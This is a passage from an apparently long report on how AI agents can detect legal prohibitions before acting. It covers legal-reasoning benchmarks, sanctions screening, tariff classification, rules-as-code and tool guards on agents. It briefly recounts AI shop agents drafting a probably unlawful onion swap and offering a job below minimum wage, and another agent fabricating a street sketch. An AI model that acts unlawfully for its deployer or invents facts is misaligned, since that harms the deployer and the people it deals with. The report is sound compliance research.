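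Models make more errors on harder cases. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on federal tax, state housing law, immigration appeals and airline baggage rules, including a small set of difficult ones from each area. On 35 hard tax calculations, where answers had to be within $1, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 44%, by translating the statute and facts into a logic program. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that ran Anthropic's shop, had the best score among models that answered directly, at 41%.

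The researchers chose the cases for their difficulty, so these scores are not typical error rates. The samples are also small, so the true figure for o3 could plausibly be from about 29% to 60%. None of the models is among the strongest of late 2026. Still, a large share of the errors were wrong answers rather than failures to answer, so the software around an agent would often have had no sign of a problem.

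The difficulty of a case seems to depend more on the number of steps needed to apply the statute than on the statute's length. The statutes in the hard housing questions averaged 588 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 2,219 across all the housing questions. Dou and colleagues also wrote out the steps of each solution as a logic program, and in four of the five sets of tasks, the programs for the hard cases were longer than average. The onion ban is an example of a short provision that takes many steps to apply.

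Giving models more time to reason did not consistently help, and skill in one area of law did not reliably carry over to another. When it answered directly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70 out of 100 on hard yes-or-no tax questions but only 7 on hard immigration appeals. Each set had about 30 cases, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a deployer should not assume that a model that does well on tax law will do well on commodity law.

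A high score on SARA may also partly reflect memorization, which wouldn't help an agent assess its own plans, since those will never have appeared in a dataset. SARA has been public since 2020, and *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) calls it the most widely used dataset in tax law, so newer models may have seen its cases in training.

### When the facts conflict or are missing

Test cases usually provide complete, consistent facts, while an agent has to assemble its facts from emails and chat messages. Sadowski and Chudziak therefore removed a necessary number, such as a taxpayer's income, from some SARA cases and added a sentence to others that contradicted a fact already in the case. They told the models to return no answer if the facts did not determine the tax.

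When a number was missing, models declined to answer in 27% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. They did much worse with contradictions. In one case, a married couple files taxes both jointly and separately in the same year. GPT-5 mini returned $6,621, the same answer it had given before the researchers added the contradiction. The four models that had done well on unaltered cases declined to answer at most 15% of the contradictory ones, and they returned roughly the original answer in 63% to 76%.

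The same four models flagged 75% to 83% of these contradictions when Sadowski and Chudziak asked them, in a separate request, only whether the facts were complete and consistent. Using software to withhold the answer whenever a model reported a contradiction reduced accuracy on clean cases by at most about five percentage points. Calculating the tax three times and looking for disagreement caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. Earlier evidence from LARA, the test of agents against EU law, also suggests that a model acting as a judge can help spot violations it would commit as an agent.

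Asking the models whether anything was missing worked badly, because they reported a missing fact in 80% of the clean cases, often citing details that a strict tax lawyer might want, such as a person's age. An agent that stopped for every gap would rarely finish anything. A list of elements could help the agent avoid this, because a missing fact matters only if some element depends on it. To apply section 2(e), for example, the agent would need to know about the engineer's investments but could ignore a missing age.

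Some contradictions are visible only to a reader who knows the law. The models caught 95% to 97% of the conflicts over filing jointly or separately, but only 30% to 59% of those in which a taxpayer had a child and also had "no dependents". A taxpayer can have a child and no dependents, because a child counts as a dependent only after meeting tests of age, residence and financial support. The models may therefore have been right not to flag some of these cases.

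The onion messages contained this subtler kind of conflict. The engineer requested a fixed-price purchase, and Cash wrote up a cash settlement. An agent could easily treat the two as the same deal because both lock in a price, but only the cash settlement looks like a swap. Before writing up any terms, Cash could have asked whether the engineer wanted the shop to supply the onions or only to cover a change in their price.

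## Screening lists and product codes used in compliance software

Some legal checks need far less interpretation than the onion contract did, because an authority has already published a list of whom or what a rule covers. Banks and traders run these checks before many transactions, using regulatory technology, software that helps firms meet legal duties. An agent could call the same software to check a name or a product description.

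### Checking names against sanctions lists

Sanctions laws restrict dealings with particular people and organizations. A screening tool takes the name of a buyer, seller or bank and returns the sanctions list entries that resemble it, each with a score. A person or another program then decides whether an entry refers to the same party.

In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the main sanctions lists. The International Trade Administration's *Consolidated Screening List* combines them with export lists from the Departments of Commerce and State. Software can query it for free, and it updates every morning with the files the agencies have supplied. The lists an agent needs depend on which countries' laws apply, so a German shop that accepts dollars may have to search the American lists too.

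A match does not always mean that the deal is illegal. The Denied Persons List names parties that have lost their export privileges, and any dealing that would violate the denial order is forbidden. A match on the Entity List may mean only that the exporter needs a license. A match on the Unverified List is a "Red Flag" that the exporter should resolve before going ahead. An agent has to check which list the entry came from, because refusing every match would turn away some lawful customers. The International Trade Administration tells users to check the official publication in the Federal Register before they act.

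### How a spelling variant slips under the threshold

A name can have many spellings, especially when converted from another alphabet, so screening tools use approximate, or "fuzzy", matching. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* describes two methods, Jaro-Winkler, which compares letters, and Soundex, which compares sounds. OFAC added a third method in 2021. The user sets a minimum score, and the tool returns only entries at or above it.

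A simpler formula shows how this works. Count the smallest number of letters that someone would have to change, add or delete to turn one name into the other (*d*), and divide by the length of the longer name (*n*):

score = 100 × (1 − *d* ÷ *n*)

The Arabic name Abd al-Rahman often becomes Abdurrahman in Turkish. Without spaces and hyphens, the two are "abdalrahman" and "abdurrahman". Both have 11 letters and they differ in two, so their similarity score is 100 × (1 − 2/11), or about 82. A screening tool would flag the match with a threshold of 80 but miss it with a threshold of 85.

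Lowering the match threshold finds more variants of a listed name but also flags more unrelated companies. Suppose the list contains a company called NPC International. "NVC International", a different company, differs by one letter and scores 94, while "N.P.C. Int'l", the same company, scores below 50. Software can turn the variant into an exact match by first removing punctuation and expanding abbreviations, but NVC International would still score 94.

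No official threshold exists, and OFAC (2014) declines to recommend one because users have to decide based on their own risks. Commercial defaults differ. LexisNexis' *OFAC & Other Watch Lists Search* uses 84%, while OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* describes a model calibrated for 0.7. These numbers come from different formulas, so an agent that switches tools cannot keep its old threshold.

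Users of screening software may still be penalized for poor choices. According to *OFAC Lists FAQ 892*, OFAC counted "weak algorithms" as an aggravating factor in its case against the payment company Payoneer. OFAC also found that MoneyGram had processed transactions for sanctioned people in federal prisons, partly because of failures in its fuzzy matching.

An agent can also miss a match by filling in too many search fields. OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021) explains that only the name field in its tool uses fuzzy matching, so a misspelled city could exclude the right entry.

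### Language models against fuzzy matching

A language model may be able to match "Int'l" to "International" and distinguish companies whose names differ by one letter. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) of the US Federal Reserve Board tested whether this helps with sanctions screening.

One study took 260 organization names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with four entries: an identical copy, an unrelated entry, a plausible variant of the original, and a similar entry that referred to something else. GPT-4o generated the last two, and the researchers reviewed them. Eight models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four developers, then scored all 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100. Several fuzzy matching methods scored the same pairs.

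Across thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true matches. The smaller models produced 80% fewer false positives and found about as many matches as the larger ones. The threshold mattered less for the language models because most of their scores were close to 0 or 100.

On raw text, the language models found 40% more true matches than the average fuzzy method. Cleaning the text first reduced that advantage to about 17%, but the models still produced fewer false positives, as one would expect from the NVC example.

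The study reports running times but not prices. The larger models took about 180 seconds on average for 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore tried a cascade, in which software accepted exact matches and pairs with a fuzzy score above 98, rejected pairs scoring below 45, and sent the rest to a language model. This took 99 seconds with virtually the same accuracy, and 49 seconds with the fastest of the larger models. A bank that screens payments as they happen would need something like this, but an agent that places a few orders a day could wait half a second for each comparison.

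The test left out the names that are hardest to match. It covered only organizations, not individuals, in ten countries whose main languages use the Latin alphabet. The most common languages of origin on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The models were also given prepared pairs to compare, so they never had to find the right entry in a full list.

### People's names and a full list

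*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tests three open-weight models on deciding, under a written bank policy, which alerts to dismiss and which to pass to a human investigator. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, took 7,103 entries for people on the UK and EU sanctions lists and created 12,200 fictional customer records, 1,200 of which represented listed people under various spellings. Fuzzy matching with a threshold of 85 raised the alerts.

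The first stage, the search that raises alerts, missed more listed people than any other stage. Fuzzy matching found every exact name, but only 69% of Turkish spellings of Arabic names and 90.5% of Turkish spellings of names from the Cyrillic alphabet. Adding an embedding search raised these figures to 74% and 96%. A model that reviews alerts, however accurate, cannot catch a person the search missed. An agent might do better by asking for the name in its original script and searching for several spellings.

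At the second stage, the models wrongly passed on 0.6 to 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 screened, compared with 24.4 for a simple rule that checked dates of birth. They also dismissed 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people who had triggered an alert. Most of one model's misses came from treating a small difference in a date, such as a swapped day and month, as proof of a different person, which was against the policy. Another model dismissed alerts that, by its own explanation, it should have passed on. All three models judged the dates correctly in about 98% of alerts.

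Huyut planned to accept the models as safe if their miss rate was at most two percentage points higher than the rule's. The models passed only because an error in the test data had given 21 listed people dates of birth that conflicted with the list. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed the test. Huyut concludes that such models can reduce investigators' work only if software with fixed rules checks the dates and a person reviews every case where the name is in doubt.

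US sanctions also cover a company if listed people together own at least half of it, even if no list names the company. Better matching cannot find a party that is missing from the list, so an agent needs ownership records as well as a name search.

### From a product to a code to a ban

Traders also have to classify their goods. Under the Harmonized System (HS), which more than 200 customs administrations use, the first two digits of a product code give the chapter, the first four the heading and the first six the subheading. Fresh onions, for example, are in subheading 0703.10. Countries then add their own digits, and the United States uses ten in total. Classification turns a product description into a code, which the agent can look up to find duties, bans and license requirements.

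According to the European Commission's *TARIC* page, the EU's free database of these rules records import and export bans on goods such as ozone-depleting substances and some products from Iran and North Korea. It also records controls on endangered species, cultural goods and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The International Trade Administration's *EU Country Commercial Guide* lists the database's markers, such as PROHI for a suspended import and RSTR for a restricted one. An agent can act on such a marker without having suspected a ban. British tariff data work similarly and include a rule few shopkeepers would think to search for, which in effect bans imports of cat and dog fur.

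U.S. Customs and Border Protection attaches other agencies' flags to product codes. For hydrofluorocarbons, gases common in refrigeration, one flag means that Environmental Protection Agency data "may be required" and another means that they are required. If an importer leaves out flagged data, the filing system returns an error message, but the goods may already be at the port by then. An agent should look up the code before it orders, especially since approvals can take time. In the simulated marketplace of *Business Arena*, agents had to apply for permits early enough to have them before they started trading.

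A missing flag on a product code does not mean the import is lawful. In one update, U.S. Customs and Border Protection reported that the Lacey Act flag had been removed from about 60 codes. The flag concerns what importers have to file, and the Act's ban on trade in illegally harvested plants applies with or without it. Another table links codes to the Agriculture Department's import requirements. APHIS, the department's plant and animal health agency, says the table relies on code descriptions and past filings, and its links do not suit every situation.

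### How accurately models choose a code

The lookup helps only if the agent has the right code. *ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) collected 18,731 rulings in which US customs had told importers how to classify a product, then trained a model on most of them and tested it on 200. *HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used 632 products from a large online marketplace, with codes assigned by human experts. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) later ran its own system on the same products.

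| System | Test | 2 digits | 4 digits | 6 digits | 8 digits | 10 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with product image, no tools | 632 marketplace products | 82% | 71% | 60% | 41% | 29% |
| SmolAgents, an agent using GPT-5, with image and web search | Same | 82% | 72% | 62% | 52% | 47% |
| Zhang and colleagues' system | Same | – | 75% | 64% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 200 customs rulings | – | – | 56% | – | 25% |
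| ATLAS | Same | – | – | 58% | – | 40% |

Experienced people assign ten-digit product codes with about 95% accuracy, according to Yang and colleagues. Web search helped GPT-5 mainly with the later digits, which differ by country, and hardly helped with the first six. When given the experts' written decision rules, the best agent's accuracy fell from 46.8% to 43.8%.

ATLAS's lead at six digits is only four products out of 200, so it means little, but its lead at ten digits is more convincing. ATLAS also costs less, at about $0.70 per 1,000 products compared with $3.30 for GPT-5. Yuvraj and Devarakonda work for a company that offers tariff software. Their test may be harder than everyday work because importers tend to ask for rulings on unclear products. But a model wrote the product descriptions while able to see the correct code, so they may contain hints.

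The main difficulty is deciding which of several facts about a product determines its code. For example, 3D printer filament made of the plastic PLA does not belong under the subheading that names PLA, because the chapter's rules put thick plastic thread in a different heading, whatever the plastic. Zhang and colleagues' system got the filament wrong even though it works through the chapter, heading and subheading in a fixed order and loads the relevant notes at each stage.

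Some of the codes treated as correct answers may be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues, who include Chinese customs officials, reviewed the 226 products on which their system disagreed with the published six-digit code. They judged that the system's code was right under the rules in 96 cases and the published code in 34. Another 83 were open to professional disagreement, and 13 had faulty data. Counting the 96 and the 13 as correct would raise accuracy from 64% to about 81%, not the 85.8% the paper reports. In Yang and colleagues' study, by contrast, another expert rechecked a tenth of the products and chose a different code for only 2% of them.

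An agent searching for bans can reduce the risk of missing one by checking more than one product code. Zhang and colleagues' system ranked the published six-digit code in its top three for 78% of products. If any of the three codes carries a ban, the agent can ask the supplier for the product detail that determines which code is correct.

### Export-control codes

Exporters of dual-use goods have to check a separate control list, which models recall much less accurately. In *Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification*, Wang, Tan and Chen (2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2 on classifying 270 items under a dual-use export control list. It classified 3.2% correctly from memory and 78% when software searched the list and offered candidate codes. A more elaborate search that moved down the list one level at a time added less than a percentage point.

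The step-by-step search made more difference on Chinese tariff codes. It reached 90.4% on easy products and 58.3% on hard ones, compared with 72.8% and 31.4% for the simpler search. The hard products differed only slightly from similar products. For example, a stainless steel plate 12 mm thick has a different code from one 6 mm thick.

Wang and colleagues revised or removed cases with missing details, so these scores reflect performance on descriptions that contain every relevant fact. A real supplier's listing may say "steel plate" without giving the thickness, which even a perfect classifier could not infer. None of these classification tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

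### Watching for new rules

Other software follows changes in the law and compares them with a firm's policies. *ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) says that financial institutions have to track more than 60,000 regulatory events a year. The system it describes collects new rules, extracts the duties in them, and looks for any that the firm's policies don't cover. It draws on 12,847 provisions from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the EU's rules for investment firms and the international Basel III standards for banks.

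The system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 83.4 out of 100 when errors at one stage could carry over to the next. If precision and recall were equal, the system would miss about one gap in six. The developers ran this test themselves, so a deployer should want an independent one before relying on such a tool.

Monitoring is useful for laws that change. For example, an alert that Sweden was dropping its kitchen requirement would have helped an agent planning a Stockholm wine bar. But a dormant ban triggers no alert, because nothing about it changes. A firm that began monitoring this year would learn of the onion ban only if Congress amended it or an agency acted on it.

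### Which prohibitions these tools would catch

All these tools work only if someone has already linked a rule to a name, a product code or a new document. If an authority maintains that link, the tool will find even a very obscure rule, such as the one on cat and dog fur. But authorities warn that their lists have gaps. The European Commission's *Integrated EU Prohibitions & Restrictions List* (2022), a guide to bans at the EU's borders, carries a notice that it is "non-exhaustive and non-binding".

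| Planned act | Tool most likely to help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a sanctioned person | Name screening | An unusual spelling, or a company the person owns |
| Importing cat fur into Britain | Product code | A supplier who calls it something else |
| Sending chocolate eggs with toys inside to Ohio | Product code, partly | The code may identify the chocolate but not the toy |
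| Buying undersized lobsters from Honduras | Product code, partly | The code does not show the lobsters' length or how someone caught them |
| Selling T-shirts on a New York sidewalk | None | The license depends on where and how the sale happens |
| The onion contract | None | The problem lies in the type of contract and who may sign it |

For the onion contract, name screening would presumably find nothing against the engineer or the shop. The product code could bring up duties and plant-health rules for imported onions, but the shop was not importing or even handling onions. No customs code covers a promise to pay the difference between two prices. Monitoring software would have had no recent change to report, and the provisions in *ComplianceNLP* do not include the CFTC's rules.

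An agent could therefore run all three checks, find nothing, and still draft a swap that the engineer probably could not lawfully enter into. Anthropic or Andon Labs could have covered this case with their own list, for example one requiring human review before any contract settled by a cash difference could proceed. But someone would have had to know that such contracts were a problem before Claudius and Seymour Cash agreed to one.

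## Legal rules written as code and checked by logic

Software can check a name or product code against a screening list, but most prohibitions depend on a combination of facts. Section 2(e), which probably forbade the onion contract, depends on the type of contract, where the parties made it and how much they have invested. Rules as code means writing such a rule in a formal language that a computer can execute or reason over. The software then always gives the same answer for the same facts and can show which condition decided the case.

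### A street vendor rule in logic

Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, adds symbols to ordinary logic, usually O for "it is obligatory that" and P for "it is permitted that". A prohibition is an obligation not to do something. A defeasible rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger rule contradicts it.

New York City's license rule for street vendors, with its exception for people who sell only printed matter, is short enough to encode by hand. A developer could write it as two rules and a ranking:

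- *r1*: sells in a public space, has no license ⇒ O(not sell)
- *r2*: sells in a public space, has no license, sells only printed matter ⇒ P(sell)
- *r2* > *r1*

The arrow means "normally leads to", and the last line means that *r2* wins if the two rules conflict.

If an agent plans to have an unlicensed person sell T-shirts from a sidewalk table, only *r1* applies, so the sale is forbidden. If the table holds only books, both rules apply and have opposite conclusions. Ordinary logic can't handle this conflict, because anything follows from a contradiction. In defeasible logic, *r2* defeats *r1* and the sale is permitted. The developer ranks *r2* higher because it is more specific, with all of *r1*'s conditions plus one more. Lawyers often settle conflicts between statutes the same way.

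The ranking also makes the rules easier to update. If the city banned every vendor, including booksellers, from one crowded street, the developer could add a third rule and rank it above *r2* without editing the other two.

The computer scientist Guido Governatori and others have used this kind of logic to check business processes. Their software works out which duties are in force at each step and whether the next step would breach one.

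### Testing a tool call

Before an agent calls a tool, such as one that books a street vendor, software can pass the details to a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of rules and facts. If a fact is unknown, the solver can try every possible value. It returns "forbidden" if the vendor's sale is forbidden for every value, "allowed" if it is allowed for every value, and "facts missing", along with the name of the fact, if the answer depends on the value.

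| Place | License | Goods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk | No | T-shirts | Forbidden |
| Sidewalk | Unknown | T-shirts | Facts missing: license |
| Sidewalk | Unknown | Books only | Allowed |
| Sidewalk | No | Unknown | Facts missing: goods |
| Inside a private shop | Unknown | T-shirts | Allowed |

In the bookseller's case, the solver ignores the unknown license because it cannot change the answer. Language models asked to spot gaps in tax cases were much less selective about which ones they flagged.

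"Allowed" means only that neither of these two rules forbids the sale. The same program would allow the onion contract and T-shirts with counterfeit logos.

Simpler systems return only "allow" or "block", so the wording of a rule determines what happens when a fact is missing. If nobody has recorded whether a seller is licensed, a rule that blocks a sale if the seller is unlicensed lets the sale through, while a rule that blocks it unless the seller has a license stops it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that favors the second form for rules about confirmation and authorization. The system also accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims. This restriction seems wise, given that Mona, the agent running the Stockholm café, made up a sketch of a street it had never seen.

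### What governments have encoded

Most official work on rules as code concerns taxes and benefits, where agencies apply the same rules to large numbers of people. OpenFisca, open-source software that began in France, calculates taxes and benefits from coded rules. Catala, a programming language that French researchers designed for this kind of law, puts each piece of code next to the legal text it implements so that a lawyer can compare them. It also lets exceptions override general rules, much as *r2* overrides *r1*. According to the Digital Government Hub, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and the National Center for Children in Poverty maintain the Policy Rules Database, which puts US public assistance programs and tax policies into a common structure.

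The OECD defines "rules as code" as an official version of the rules that computers can use. Much existing code doesn't meet this definition because governments have not adopted it as official. The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) reports that no US government agency publishes its benefits eligibility code as open source, so outside groups have to write their own versions.

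An agent could use a benefits calculator, but it would rarely help the agent decide whether a purchase is legal. Working out a household's benefits under one program takes only that program's rules, while clearing a purchase means checking every rule that might forbid it.

### Having language models write the code

If models could reliably translate statutes into code, encoding them would cost much less. The Digital Benefits Network at Georgetown University's Beeck Center worked with the university's Massive Data Institute to test GPT-4o on this task in 2024 and early 2025, using the rules for SNAP, the US food assistance program.

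At first the researchers asked the model to find the rules in policy documents, but the results depended too much on how they worded the prompt. They then wrote a template by hand, with a blank for each rule, such as the income limit for each family size. GPT-4o filled it in for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. From memory, it got none of the income or asset limits right. When software supplied passages from the state manuals, it filled in almost everything correctly. One of the remaining errors, about how long benefits last in Georgia, occurred because the relevant text was missing from the collection and the model filled in the blank anyway.

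In another experiment, the Digital Benefits Network had GPT-4o write a program that decides whether someone in Georgia has to register for work to receive SNAP. The researchers supplied an excerpt they had checked by hand for completeness. With a short prompt, the model wrote code that used the applicant's school status without asking for it, and the program crashed. A detailed prompt with eight steps worked best, but the answers were only partly correct.

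The model lost details at each stage when it wrote a summary, then an outline of the program, then the code, although the researchers had expected this sequence to improve the results. The summary left out exemptions for people aged 51 to 59 who are unfit for work or care for a young child, which would make the program too strict. The outline would make it too lenient because it exempted every caretaker without checking whom they cared for. The final code did not run.

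Models newer than GPT-4o also make translation errors. OpenAI's o3, for example, failed most of the hard tax calculations in DeonticBench even when it translated the statute and facts into a logic program. If the program misstates the law, running it exactly as written can still give the wrong answer.

Yu and colleagues measured the errors a model makes when it extracts rules from company policies. They had Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, read an airline's customer service policy five times. It proposed 79 rules, including repeats, and 29 of them (37%) had structural defects. So did 7 of the 53 rules it proposed for a retailer. For example, the model turned an instruction to authenticate customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. A stronger model made some of the same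 kinds of mistakes. Software could catch these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools, without using a solver.

A coded rule can also run without errors and mean the opposite of the policy. A phone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The system turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying past conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests that agents made in successful tasks. This method needs many past cases, and a deployer that encoded an obscure ban backward might have none.

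Another way to find mistakes is to write the rules twice and compare the versions. *MANTRA* (2026), which generates compliance tests for agents, uses the solver Z3 to search for a sequence of actions for which two encodings give different results. A difference shows that at least one encoding is wrong. If both contain the same misreading, the solver will not find it.

### Guards on an agent's tools

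Developers have made most progress with company policies, which are shorter than statutes and refer to a known set of tools. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, an IBM system. A model matches each rule in a policy to the tools it restricts and writes examples of requests that comply with the rule or break it. The model turns these examples into tests, then writes and revises code until the code passes or the model runs out of attempts. This code, called a guard, runs before each use of the tool. If the planned action breaks a rule, the agent gets an explanation and has to revise its plan.

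The researchers tested this on 22 simulated airline tasks in which a customer asked for something the policy forbade. With guards, the agent's success rate on a single attempt rose from 45% to 69%, and the share of tasks it completed in all ten attempts rose from 23% to 50%. Making the agent reread the policy before each action raised that share only to 27%.

The guards still had many errors. On 61 tests the researchers wrote by hand, guards written by GPT-4.1 passed 82% on average when people had matched the rules to the tools, and 75% when a model had. The best overall matching score, an F1 of 0.80, fell to between 0.65 and 0.73 when the researchers added irrelevant policies to the document. A statutory code contains far more irrelevant text. Langflow, a tool for building agents that now includes ToolGuard, lets a person review and edit each guard before approving it.

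NOMOS also puts checks in front of an agent's tools. Yu and colleagues found that, with these checks, the share of actions that changed something, such as a booking, and violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail agent. The airline agent also took 116 such actions instead of 353, because the software refused many of them. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 39% to 48% for the airline agent and fell from 52% to 50% for the retail agent, though either change could be due to chance.

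Checking one action at a time can catch a mistake only after the agent has taken steps it cannot undo. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent first write a complete plan in a language that verification software can read. In the paper's example, an airline may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer has not flown any part of it. A plan that skips this check fails verification before the agent uses any tool, and the agent must repair it. A monitor also checks each action as it happens, in case the agent departs from the plan. Across 207 tasks and four models, no action violated the encoded rules, while the best alternative method reached 93% compliance.

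Whole plans also need checking, because steps that each look lawful can add up to a violation. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) examines this problem in business workflows. Suppose a shop's agent records three cash payments of $4,000 for the same purchase. Each is below the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash to the US tax authorities, but the law counts related payments together. A guard that checked each payment separately would miss the duty to report.

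Tool guards have a related weakness in enforcing duties, because a guard runs only when the agent tries to use a tool. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge that ToolGuard cannot catch an agent that omits an action the policy requires. *PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses this by turning a policy into a chart of steps and prompting the agent to complete the required ones.

All these systems also need a person or program to extract facts from conversations. Seymour Cash set out the onion contract in a chat message, so a guard would have had to infer from the text that the shop was making a contract. One system that uses formal logic tests some conditions by searching messages for listed keywords, and *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that a paraphrase can evade this search. A language model could classify the message instead, but the answer would be only as reliable as the model, even with a rigorous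 solver.

### What a solver can and cannot prove

A solver can prove that an act satisfies the encoded rules, but not that those rules match the law or include every law that matters. The perfect score in Soteria guarantees only compliance with the encoded rules. He and colleagues had a model draft the rules, then went through the policy clause by clause to correct the drafts and add what was missing. If they had overlooked a clause, the agent could have violated it and still scored 100%.

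Omissions of this kind affected the retail results in NOMOS. Of the 40 violations that got past the software, 21 broke two policy clauses that the system had never encoded. One restricts where refunds can go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for the same item. The researchers' own checker also missed violations of these clauses at first, and correcting it raised the measured violation rate from 3.3% to 6.9%. The researchers were working with a single shop's written policy and knew which document to encode, whereas with law someone first has to find the documents.

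Making code match the law is difficult partly because a program must return a definite answer even where the law may not have one. For example, a literal encoding of the Commodity Exchange Act would treat a farmer's ordinary promise to deliver onions in January as a contract for future delivery, because onions do not legally count as a commodity. A court might reject that reading, but a program would apply it to every onion sale.

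O'Keefe and colleagues note that designers of law-following AI must choose between following a law's text and following its purpose. They also warn that automatic compliance could give rarely enforced rules an effect that legislators never intended. As a partial remedy, they discuss representing a legal argument as a graph, with a source of law or a reason attached to each step, so that a lawyer can see which step to dispute. Researchers have built such graphs for subjects including US trade secret law and the ownership of wild animals.

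### EADC and laws in predicate logic

Zhang and colleagues write that they built EADC, the set of 4,435 questions on hidden compliance risks, by first translating Chinese and EU laws into first-order predicate logic, which can express rules such as "for every *x*, if *x* is a street vendor without a license, *x* may not sell". They linked laws, risks and detection rules in a graph, used models to generate questions from it, and had legal experts review and correct the results. Because the questions were generated from this graph, EADC may not test whether the logical encoding matches the law.

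However, the paper contains no example of a law written as a formula, and it reports no test of whether the encoding matches the law. A language model, not a solver, grades the answers against lists of points to include and avoid. Its grades on 36 answers correlated well with a person's (0.82), but this shows only that the grading was fairly consistent.

The published examples also suggest that the graph did not keep every question coherent. One is a request for a rule that would use religious holidays "in the insurance pricing system to reduce interview invitations", which confuses insurance with hiring. Some source rules would also be hard to encode, such as a duty to respect "social morality". EADC is therefore useful evidence about whether models detect legal risks, but not about whether anyone can translate these laws into logic accurately.

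### The cost for common and rare transactions

Defenders of rules as code can reply that nobody needs to encode all law, because a small number of rules covers most transactions. This argument works well for rules like the minimum wage. When Claudius offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, an automated check against California's minimum wage would have caught the problem. Many employers could use the same check, which would only need updating when the rate changed.

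A company can also encode its own policy once and use the rules for many tasks. He et al. checked their encoded rules by hand, then reused them for every task in the same domain, such as airline bookings. Encoding law probably takes much more work than encoding a short company policy. Government lawyers take months to compile even the tables of state unemployment insurance law that Hariri and Ho used, which are only for people to read.

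For a rare transaction, the cost is just as high but the encoded rule gets little use. A rule is worth encoding if

*n* × *p* × *L* > *C*

where *n* is the number of transactions it will check, *p* is the chance that it prevents a violation in each, *L* is the average loss from a violation, and *C* is the cost of writing and maintaining it. For one office shop, *n* for a rule on onion contracts may be one. *C* may also be higher than for a familiar law, because few court decisions explain what the words mean.

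Encoding laws would be more practical if the work were shared. If each federal crime took four hours to encode, the estimated 5,199 crimes in the U.S. Code would take about 20,800 hours, or roughly ten years of work for one person. That is too much for a shop but not for a government or a large AI company. At the same rate, the 1.1 million restrictions in federal regulations would take about 2,200 years, not counting state and city law. Four hours is also optimistic for a provision like the onion ban, which depends on a chain of definitions.

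For rare rules, developers can save work by encoding only a trigger, such as the name of the goods, and leaving the rest in ordinary language. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses keywords this way to block forbidden requests before an agent acts on them. For obscure laws, a match should bring up the provision for the agent to read instead of blocking the request, since most purchases of onions are lawful. A trigger on "onions" would have brought up the onion ban as soon as the engineer asked for a price, but not section 2(e), which doesn't mention onions. For that section, the developer would have needed another trigger for contracts that pay a price difference.

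## Deciding whether to proceed, ask or refuse

Once an agent has found a provision that might apply, it has to decide whether to go ahead, change the plan, ask a person or refuse, usually without being sure whether the act is illegal.

### When asking is worth the cost

Let *p* be the probability that the act is illegal, *L* the loss if the agent carries out an illegal act, and *c* the cost of asking a person who would settle the matter. Going ahead has an expected loss of *pL*. Asking costs *c* and avoids that loss, so asking is better than going ahead when

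*pL* > *c*

Suppose an illegal deal would cost the deployer $5,000, and finding out whether a deal is legal takes $50 worth of someone's time. The agent should then ask whenever the chance of illegality is above 1%. That chance depends partly on how good the agent's search was. If 5% of unusual deals are illegal and the agent finds no ban using a search that catches 90% of them, the chance that the deal is illegal is about 0.5% and the expected loss is $26, so the agent can go ahead. If the search catches only 24% of bans, the chance is 3.8% and the expected loss is $192, so the agent should ask.

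Refusing has a cost too, because the deployer loses the benefit of an act that may have been lawful. If that benefit is *G*, asking is better than refusing when

(1 − *p*)*G* > *c*

Asking whether a small deal is lawful often costs more than the deal is worth. A fixed price on $260 worth of onions might be worth $20 to the engineer, but if only a lawyer could say whether the contract was lawful, the answer might cost $300. The agent could refuse, or it could offer to deliver real onions in January for the same price, which would probably be lawful. It should look for a change like this before asking anyone.

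If a reviewer recognizes only half of illegal deals, asking prevents only half of the expected loss, so *p* has to be twice as high before asking is worthwhile. But an agent that plans 100 deals of the same kind can ask once and use the answer for all of them, so asking is worthwhile even if *p* is a hundredth as high.

The rule resembles a negligence test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Jurors may judge a deployer differently. In the proceedings of a 2025 workshop on law-following AI, O'Keefe and colleagues report that jurors deciding negligence cases give much more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. If other firms' agents routinely ask before signing unusual contracts, a deployer whose agent never asks may look careless, even if it calculated that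 asking wasn't worth the cost.

### What the rule leaves out

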